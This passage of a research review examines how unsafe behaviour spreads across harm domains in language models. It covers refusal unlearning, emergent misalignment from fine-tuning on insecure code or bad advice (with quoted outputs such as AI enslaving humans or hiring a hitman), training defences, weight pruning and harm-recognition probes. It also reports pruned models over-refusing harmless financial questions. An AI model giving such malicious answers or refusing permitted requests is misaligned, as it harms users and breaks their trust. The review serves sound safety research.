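In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector aligned most closely with physical-safety prompts, and physical safety was the only other domain where unlearning refusal on cybersecurity badly weakened refusal. The physical-safety vector overlapped broadly with all the other domains, and unlearning refusal on physical safety weakened refusal in nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the loss of refusal spreads more between domains that overlap more.

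Two interventions are very little evidence that overlap is related to spread. If the two were unrelated, the domain closest to cybersecurity would be the most damaged by chance one time in six, and the intervention with the broader overlap would be the more damaging half the time. Both would happen about one time in twelve, and the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the damage. Toxicity fits the pattern poorly, since it overlapped with physical safety but barely changed in Mistral. In Qwen, unlearning cybersecurity reduced refusal most in sensitive content, not in physical safety, although both changes were small enough to be mostly chance.

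It is also unclear what the overlap consists of, because the researchers built the concept vectors from each domain's prompts alone. Without harmless prompts on the same subject for comparison, the vectors may reflect topic, length or style as much as danger. Joad and colleagues found that the internal directions behind refusals correspond mainly to the model's reason for refusing and can be separated from the prompt's topic. The model could therefore represent two domains similarly and still refuse their prompts for different reasons.

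In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a better method to separate danger from topic. For each of 11 categories of harm, they compared 100 harmful prompts with harmless ones that closely matched them in topic and form. From each category's difference, they subtracted the part that all the categories shared, then added the remainder to the model's processing of harmless instructions. This often made three models judge the instructions harmful when the remainder came from hate or adult content, but it had little or no effect when it came from malware, which suggests that models recognise malware requests as harmful mainly through the shared part. If overlap alone determined how far damage spreads, removing refusal in cybersecurity should have weakened it in many other domains, but in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment it mostly didn't.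 One possible explanation is that the altered models still recognised cyberattacks as harmful but had learned to comply anyway.

Better evidence for the general idea comes from a different kind of intervention. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) studied fine-tuning data that makes models broadly harmful, using five models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The internal features linked to this data were closer to features for harmful behaviour than those linked to other data. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, considerably more than removing examples at random. This indicates that the closeness is more than a coincidence in those models, but the study trained models on harmful examples rather than removing their refusals.

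The natural next step would be to unlearn refusal in each of the seven domains in turn, using the same training method and several runs for each. This would give 42 pairs, each with one altered and one untouched domain, and the researchers could publish their predictions based on overlap before measuring any damage.

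## Harmful advice in one field and behaviour in others

In its original sense, emergent misalignment means that a model fine-tuned on data such as insecure code or bad medical advice gives malicious answers to harmless questions about other subjects. This differs from a loss of refusals, because the model has no reason to refuse these questions. A benchmark of hazardous queries can therefore miss the effect entirely.

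Several groups have reproduced the finding that training a model on harmful advice in one field can lead to unsafe behaviour in others. Models trained on correct answers in the same field mostly don't show this spread, so the evidence is better controlled than in the editing and unlearning experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it varies greatly with the test questions. The spread also seems to depend more on the kind of request than on its subject, so sorting results only by domain can hide much of the pattern.

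### Insecure code and harmless questions

The first case appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

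The researchers then asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers the model said that AI should enslave humans, or advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect.

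GPT-4o also acted as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. According to the article's supplement, the researchers dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The misalignment rate is therefore a share of coherent answers, so a model whose answers are mostly incoherent could still have a high rate.

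Comparison models trained on secure code did not become similarly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. A referee in the *Peer Review File* thought this gave the model too much credit. A mention of teaching is a strong cue, and the model may simply have learned to behave differently when it is present.

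The remaining comparison model shows that emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal. The researchers fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests, and it did so without becoming broadly malicious. The insecure-code models showed roughly the opposite pattern and typically still refused openly harmful requests. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar result for a model trained on bad financial advice. That model gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

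The same referee objected that it was unsurprising that narrow training could weaken safety everywhere, because earlier work had already traced refusal to a single direction inside the model. The comparison models are fairly good evidence against this objection. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had no safety training and therefore rarely refused requests to begin with, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate. However, they had to put the questions inside a programming task to get usable answers, which made the test much more similar to the training data.

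### From code to medical, financial and sports advice

Insecure code is an unusual thing to train a chat model on, and later researchers mostly used bad advice. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues made three datasets of such advice, covering medicine, finance (6,000 questions) and extreme sports. In one example, a user asks what gear matters most for kayaking in rapids, and the assistant replies that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. Betley and colleagues report misalignment rates of up to 40% in models trained on these datasets, and the effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

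Chua, Betley and colleagues used subtly harmful advice on medicine, law and security. The rates below come from the *Peer Review File*, except the 0%, which *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites from the same work.

| Training set | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 48% | 0% |
| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |

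The choice of subject made little difference in GPT-4.1 but a lot in Qwen. The figures can also vary for the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein quote a figure of about 42%, also from Chua and colleagues, for Qwen3-32B after medical training. It presumably differs from the 18% because it comes from a different set of test questions.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of subjects. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 prompts, using a stricter judge that counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious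 intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on wrong answers from any of the eight domains produced a similar degree of misalignment, and training on correct answers produced none. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones, which fits poorly with the idea that a model must be trained on blatant malice to become malicious. However, the difference may partly arise because the judge excluded absurd answers, which the models trained on obvious errors gave more often.

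Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers without showing it any examples of them, and it became misaligned. Fine-tuning on text written by people had a weaker effect, producing misalignment only in models that were also slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand. Nearly all the clear evidence so far comes from text written by other language models.

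### Why a model learns the broad lesson

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why this usually doesn't happen. They showed that a narrow solution exists by adding a penalty to the training. Such a penalty generally has the form

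*L* = *L*(harmful examples) + *λ* · *D*(new model, original model)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted word probabilities have moved from the original's, and *λ* sets how much this movement costs. With the penalty, a model can learn the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned.

The researchers then found that the general solution fits the harmful training examples better than the narrow one, with a lower loss. It is also more stable, because disturbing it does less damage to what the model has learned, and it has more influence on the model's behaviour on the kind of text used for its original training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, add that the general solution needs a smaller change to the model's weights, and that a narrowly trained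 model soon becomes broadly misaligned if training continues without the penalty.

Each small step of training lowers the loss, so training tends to find the solution that lowers the loss most for a given amount of change. If "give harmful answers" is a smaller change than "give harmful answers about medicine only", most training runs will end with the first. The strongest evidence for this is that the model returns to broad misalignment after the penalty is lifted, without any new kind of data. However, the comparison between the narrow and broad solutions depends on how the researchers obtained the narrow one. The penalty discourages change of any kind, which may produce a more awkward narrow solution than another method would.

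It also does not explain why the general solution should be easy to learn. Wang and colleagues argue that the model already contains something close to it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the 1,000 of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features whose activity on the test prompts rose most after training on bad data. They then added each one to the original model's internal vectors and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

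The most powerful of the ten features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activity distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. On this account, the original training on human text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kinds who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

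The experiments that alter the feature directly show that it affects behaviour and is not merely correlated with it. But the term "persona" may suggest a more unified set of behaviours than the results support. Strengthening the toxic feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and models trained on different subjects misbehaved in different ways. Models trained on insecure code differed most from the others. They produced more talk of control and privacy violations, and harmful advice to users was less common.

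Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and dispute that misalignment has one general direction. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different datasets converge on the same internal direction. Li and colleagues compared such directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

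They then tried removing the directions from the model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction derived from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. So the convergence Soligo and colleagues found probably holds among datasets of similar form and fails across different ones. There could be several general solutions, each easy to learn from a different kind of data.

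Their other argument against personas is less convincing. They compared fine-tuned models with unaltered models instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models gave their worst answers to prompts resembling the training data, but on average the instructed models showed no such pattern. However, results for the instructed models varied widely, and Olmo showed the pattern as strongly when instructed as after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' explanation also doesn't require fine-tuning to work exactly like an instruction, because a feature can be one cause of misalignment and still be more active on some prompts than on others.

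### How large the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues selected their eight questions after seeing which ones drew interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%, compared with 20% on the eight. The referee added that the rate was about 3% or less for every other model. Betley and colleagues replied that the 48 questions were meant to show that the effect was not confined to the original eight, that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on them, and that the existence of the effect mattered more than its exact size.

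That reply is fair for a paper announcing a phenomenon, but the size of the effect matters for measuring spread. If we divide the misalignment rate by the 80% of programming tasks on which GPT-4o wrote insecure code, we get a rough equivalent of the transfer ratio, which is 0.25 on the eight questions and 0.08 on the 48. The lower figure is close to the averages from the NicheHazardQA experiment and from unlearning refusal on cybersecurity in Mistral. But insecure code and malicious answers are different kinds of harm, so we shouldn't rely heavily on this ratio.

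Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether overtraining explains the effect. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters separately on secure and insecure code, in two runs, and had them complete 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters.

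When misalignment appeared, it was usually late in training. The last saved version without a significant loss of alignment had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average, and at least 90% in five of seven runs. The researchers could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This kept 97.7% of the task performance and reduced misalignment by 76.5%.

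Betley and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite from their own training curves. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept getting better at writing insecure code after misalignment began, so they doubted that stopping training early would be a simple remedy. The two findings are compatible if a developer who stops early has to give up the last few per cent of performance on the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. An abstract for the paper reports that none of 29 learning schedules, tested on one model and dataset, improved broad alignment without a higher training loss.

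However, "overtrained" is a poor description of models trained on harmful advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same benchmark. This happened when they had learned 39% of the task on average, and stopping early never prevented it while keeping 90% of the task. They attribute this to overlap between the benchmark and the training data, since both concern safety and harm. Falsehoods on TruthfulQA, which is further from the training data, appeared in seven of the 12 models and were easier to avoid. The findings that the effect is rare in open models and has a threshold of 200 billion parameters therefore apply to insecure code, not to advice.

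Early stopping may also hide some misalignment without preventing it. The researchers chose as the safe version the latest one without a significant difference, so a smaller difference may have gone undetected. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

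Other results cast doubt on the measurements. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens, which are words or fragments of words, to the end of each of the eight standard questions. Across 200 such variations, the average harmfulness score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate of misalignment in Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. With only eight short questions, a difference between two models could easily come from how the questions are worded.

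Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely realigned a misaligned GPT-4o, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao and colleagues saw similarly fast recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, within 40 examples of good financial advice, and at first they couldn't make the model misaligned again. They then noticed the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Their experiment used one model and mainly one subject, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but every comparison of good and bad training answers should match the lengths of the answers.

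### Subject, task and format

Most of these studies vary the domain of the training data but not the task, which is usually giving advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied both. They combined each of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 datasets, each with 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the harmful answers from one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on all 12.

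Misalignment spread quite evenly across domains but unevenly across tasks. A model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject also tutored harmfully in the others, and it was usually most misaligned on the task it was trained on. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. Two smaller models gave similar results.

To check this with full control over the data, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. The domain determined which elements a sequence could contain, and the task determined which of them the model had to pick as the answer. Each task had two valid answers, one of which the researchers labelled "misaligned". When they trained the model to give the misaligned answer for one combination of domain and task, the behaviour spread much further to new domains with the same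 task than to new tasks in a similar domain. It also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well, although that comparison included only six tasks. Nothing in the artificial data is harmful, so the pattern doesn't require a concept of evil and seems to be a general feature of how such models learn.

Misalignment also depends on the format of the test. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences, containing many numbers such as 666, that a model wrote after being told to be evil. The resulting model was most misaligned when the test questions imitated the layout of the training prompts. Models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected, were also more misaligned when they had to answer in a Python template.

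Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data while trying to keep its content. They rewrote medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and insecure code as conversations about programming. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions. However, the conversion also changed some of the content. In one printed example, the original code contains a silent flaw, while in the conversational version the assistant gives more openly bad advice, telling the user that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness".

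They could also predict which test prompts would draw harmful answers. For each of 822 real user prompts, they measured the distance between its internal representation in the original model and the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern comes from the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that internal activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

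The correlation of −0.73 would probably be a good deal weaker for single prompts, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the best-performing layer. For the three advice datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. Askin and colleagues call this room a prompt's "EM surface", and found more misalignment on prompts that a judge model had rated as having more of it. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where it was not strongly related to distance in that way. Distance also did not predict the effect of the random tokens.

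Requests on different subjects may also be close together in this sense, such as a request for advice about money and one for advice about health. The same damaged model would therefore show a wide spread of unsafe behaviour across domains on a benchmark that contains only requests for advice, and less spread on one that also includes summaries and critiques.

### What defences during training preserve and lose

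A company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to prevent broad misalignment without blocking legitimate training. Some customers may even want narrow misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that produces realistic but wrong medical advice to test medical students. Kaczér and colleagues compared defences on four harmful datasets (code, law, medicine and security) and on harmless tasks. Their summary of the main methods is as follows:

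| Method | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow harmful task | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Adding an "evil" vector during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Instruction to be evil during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random harmless examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected harmless examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

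The KL penalty discourages all change, so it also makes harmless tasks harder to learn if they differ a lot from the model's usual behaviour. The next two methods supply the bad disposition during training, either as a vector added to the model's internal activity or as an instruction, known as an inoculation prompt. This reduces the pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and developers remove the vector or prompt before using the model. In reinforcement learning, this approach can stop the model from learning the task. The inoculation prompt also worked less well in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 32-billion-parameter one.

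Mixing in harmless examples preserves learning, but random examples protect only moderately and make answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues did better by choosing examples that an aligned model finds likely and misaligned models find unlikely. For each candidate they calculated

*s* = (*L*(misaligned) − *L*(aligned)) / (*L*(aligned) + *ε*)

where *L* is a model's average loss per token on the answer and *ε* is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. An answer with a loss of 3 under the misaligned models and 2 under the aligned one scores about 0.5. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent on general questions, so they filtered those out. The misaligned models used for scoring had never trained on the customer's dataset, so the method doesn't depend on knowing the harmful subject in advance.

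*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompts. All three could remove misalignment on the usual questions, but when the questions included cues from the training context, the models again showed serious misbehaviour of kinds absent from the training data. Success on standard tests may therefore not show that a remedy has worked. Kaczér and colleagues' selected examples are a form of mixing, so they also need to be tested with such cues.

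### Separating a changed disposition from leaked subject matter

Some answers count as misaligned only because the model has carried its training material into an unrelated question. Betley and colleagues found this problem in the Qwen model that had no safety training. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, such a model might list harmless policies but include a command that deletes a computer's files, and the judge would rate the answer misaligned. The researchers raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that most of the remaining answers contained some other kind of harm. Some cases were still unclear, such as a line of web code that displays the message "join my cult".

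Bad advice is harder to separate from spread to other domains, because it looks natural in answer to many questions. Ten of Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts concern health. If the judge counted dangerous health advice as misaligned, a model trained on bad health advice could score 23% on this set with no spread to other domains. This leakage is not the main cause of their results, because training on car maintenance or mathematics had a similar effect. It could still account for much of any one model's score, and for some of the difference between medical advice and code in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment.

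A benchmark can separate wider misalignment from leaked training behaviour by recording the domain of each test question and the kind of harm in each answer, then reporting separately the harms that never occurred in the training data. A judge given a description of the training set could do the labelling. Cues from the training context can reveal misalignment that ordinary questions miss, but they also make leakage more likely because they bring the test closer to the training data. Reporting new harms separately resolves this conflict. For example, if a model trained on insecure code praises a dictator when a question is laid out like a programming task, the cue has exposed a changed disposition, whereas more insecure code would show only that the model is reproducing its training.

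The comparison model should have trained on correct answers to the same questions, matched in length and format, because the style of its training answers can carry over into its other answers too. There should be far more than eight test questions, and they need to vary in task and length as well as subject, with several wordings of each. Results for individual questions are also worth publishing, because a rate of 10% could mean that a model answers every question badly one time in ten, or that it always fails on the same tenth of the questions, and only the first would be broad misalignment.

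## Whether different kinds of harm share machinery inside the model

If a model uses the same internal parts to write malware and hate speech, changing those parts to alter one should also affect the other. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They found the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that support harmful answers in one domain, pruned them by setting them to zero, and tested the model in another domain. Pruning the weights for malware also made models much less able to produce hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

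This is good evidence that different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same weights. It is weaker evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads across domains, because an intervention that removes refusals in one domain may not change those weights. Models also seem to detect harm partly through domain-specific signals, and they can still detect it after they stop refusing.

### Scoring the weights

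Orgad and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 AdvBench requests. For every weight *W*, they then calculated

*I*(*W*) = *W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*

averaged over the answers. Here *L* = −log *p*(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the harmful answer likely, and the derivative is the rate at which *L* changes with *W*. Setting *W* to zero changes *L* by roughly −*I*. If *W* is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.5, then *I* is −0.1, and removing the weight raises *L* by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers therefore looked for the most negative scores. Weights with positive scores hold harmful answers back, so they left those alone.

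Many of the same weights also matter for harmless answers. To protect ordinary abilities, the researchers scored all the weights again on 412 harmless Alpaca instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and pruned only

*S* = *S*(harmful, top *q*) − *S*(harmless, top *p*)

that is, the weights in the top fraction *q* for harmful answers but outside the top fraction *p* for harmless ones. This came to about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama.

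For Llama, *q* was 0.004%, so at least three-quarters of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers must have been in the protected set. The pruned weights are therefore only the parts of the machinery for harmful answers that are not needed for ordinary tasks. Orgad and colleagues state that a model that keeps only these weights stops working.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to write, so they tested the pruned models under attacks that bypass refusal. In the strongest main test, they disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. StrongREJECT's classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. On held-out AdvBench requests, Llama's average score was 0.79 before pruning, and pruning cut it by 82–97%, depending on how much loss of factual accuracy they allowed.

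The effect was smaller on HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests, where pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller pruned Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. Pruning failed against the 16-example version of another attack, which fills the prompt with invented examples of compliance. The pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218.

### From one domain to another

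For the cross-domain test, the researchers scored weights using AdvBench requests from one domain and tested the pruned model on HEx-PHI requests from another. Malware that steals personal data is also a privacy violation, so they left out requests for such malware when they pruned for malware and tested on privacy. A judge model labelled the requests, and the researchers checked both sets by hand for remaining overlap. They tested a pair of domains only if at least 50 requests remained for pruning.

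A matrix gives the percentage fall in harmfulness for each pair of domains. Pruning for any single domain substantially reduced harmful answers in others. For example, pruning for malware also reduced harmful answers involving adult content, hate speech and physical harm. Orgad and colleagues report transfer across "almost all" pairs. AdvBench's phrasing is unlikely to explain the transfer, because the test requests came from a different benchmark.

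They also compared the sets of weights using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. The sets for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while a harmful domain and trivia questions shared almost no weights. The low overlap with trivia may partly reflect the form of the answers, since trivia answers are short facts and most AdvBench answers carry out an instruction. Comparing two harmless kinds of instruction, such as cooking and car repair, would show how much overlap comes from the form of the answer alone.

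The controls are stronger evidence that these weights have a special role in harmful answers. Pruning random weights, matched in number and size within each part of the model, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Pruning the next-highest-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less than pruning the top ones, although the difference was modest in Llama. When the researchers targeted factual recall instead, factual accuracy and harmful answers declined together, so the method can't isolate every ability.

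A low harmfulness score can still come from refusals or incoherent text. Pruned models often went back to refusing even after a compliant opening, and when they could not refuse, they often wrote repetitive nonsense. The cross-domain matrix comes from tests with refusal disabled, so extra refusals can't explain much of it, but nonsense can. The loss of coherence was at least selective, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's coherence score falling from 0.96 to 0.75 on harmful requests but only from 0.94 to 0.93 on trivia.

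The separation between harmful and ordinary weights seems to come from safety training. OLMo-3-7B has public versions from successive training stages, so the researchers could track how the separation developed. With refusal disabled and a loss of up to ten points in trivia accuracy, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the next stage, direct preference optimisation. The separation was clearer in larger Qwen models and absent in one with 1.5 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues infer that harmful abilities become more shared as models grow, but this comparison measured how separable harmful answers are from ordinary ability, not how much domains share with each other.

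### Effects on harmless requests

The protected set did not prevent side effects. Pruning mostly preserved general benchmark scores, with the largest drop in instruction-following, but it made the models noticeably more cautious. The researchers measured this caution with harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading.

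| Model | Long answers, before → after | Apologies, before → after | Refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0.0% → 73.0% | 0.0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0.0% → 45.9% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

Llama became nearly useless for financial advice, while the Qwen models usually apologised and then answered anyway. The fall in harmful answers across domains therefore came with over-refusal in at least one related harmless subject. Orgad and colleagues did not test harmless questions related to each of the other domains, so it is hard to know how much of the transfer is specific to harm and how much reflects general caution about sensitive subjects.

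### Recognising harm and refusing it

Pruning affected a model's ability to write harmful answers much more than its ability to recognise a harmful request. Orgad and colleagues asked the models whether a request was harmful and, separately, asked them to explain why. The figures below come from tests in which the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after |
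|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The paper describes recognition as largely intact. This is accurate for harmful requests but overstated for harmless ones, since the pruned Llama wrongly flagged about a third of them. When the beginning of the answer was not supplied, the pruned Qwen refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions, and both models refused almost every request for an explanation. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the models' ability to write harmful answers, so the knowledge needed for those answers also survived.

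*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* examined the opposite case, in which refusal weakens and harmful answers become more common. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the formatting that comes just before the answer. At each position they measured

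*d*′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

and divided it by the original model's *d*′, so a result of 1 means that the separation is unchanged.

The ratio at the end of the request stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, its median was 0.38 in the versions where refusal had weakened and 0.87 in the others. The ratio there was lower in versions whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). Within a single model, the requests it answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side. These models apparently still represented requests as harmful, but less of that information reached the point where the answer starts.

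The probes are less reliable than their near-perfect scores suggest. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could partly learn to tell the collections apart. Probes reading the original models at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from two other benchmarks. With requests from other sources, the ratio at the end of the request fell to 0.84 where refusal had weakened, still well above the 0.46 just before the answer. Probes also show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

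This result supports the idea that Mushtaq and colleagues' models still recognised cyberattacks as harmful after they had stopped refusing them. But some ways of removing refusal also weaken recognition. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind refusal in Qwen2.5-14B, the share of harmful requests it classified as harmful fell from 99% to 63% with one method and 18% with another. The probe study also pooled its harmful requests, so its results would not show whether recognition weakened more in some domains than in others.

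### Signals specific to one domain

If all recognition of harm went through one shared signal, removing that signal should leave nothing that makes a model treat a request as harmful. The experiment by Park and colleagues, described earlier, tested this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each domain, *v* is the average difference between a model's vectors for the harmful prompts and for the matched harmless ones. A set of pairs pooled from all the domains gave a general harm vector *g*. They then calculated the domain's "category residual",

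*r* = *v* − (*v* · *ĝ*) *ĝ*

where *ĝ* is *g* scaled to length 1. The subtracted term is the part of *v* that lies along the general direction. In two dimensions, if *ĝ* is (1, 0) and *v* is (3, 4), the residual is (0, 4).

Adding these residuals to harmless instructions made the models classify some of the instructions as harmful, most often with the residuals for hate and adult content. The 11 domains ranked almost the same by the size of this effect in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training.

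The effect on refusal was less consistent. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate of "harmful" verdicts by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals 1.0% of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised the rate of "harmful" verdicts by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. A domain-specific harm signal can therefore strongly affect the model's verdicts but rarely make it refuse.

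Some of the difference between domains may come from the prompt pairs. One adult-content pair contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so the two differ in sexual content as well as in whether a model should refuse. Adding that difference to an innocent instruction could make it look sexual, and the model might then reasonably call it harmful. The researchers also scaled every residual to the same length within a model before adding it, so their results show what each domain's signal can do at a given strength, but not how strong it is in normal use.

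The findings on residuals and shared weights are compatible, because Park and colleagues studied how a model reads a request, while the pruning experiment concerned the weights that produce the answer. A model could recognise hate and malware in partly different ways and still use many of the same weights to write both. The signals for different harms may also merge as the model processes a request. Residuals have no component along the general harm direction at the layer where the researchers add them, but most increased alignment with that direction in later layers more than random vectors did.

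### Weights behind emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on bad advice in one field. They used the medical, financial and extreme-sports datasets from Turner, Soligo and colleagues. For each field, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer 1,000 more questions and used those answers to score the weights. They then pruned the highest-scoring weights from the original model and fine-tuned the result on bad advice.

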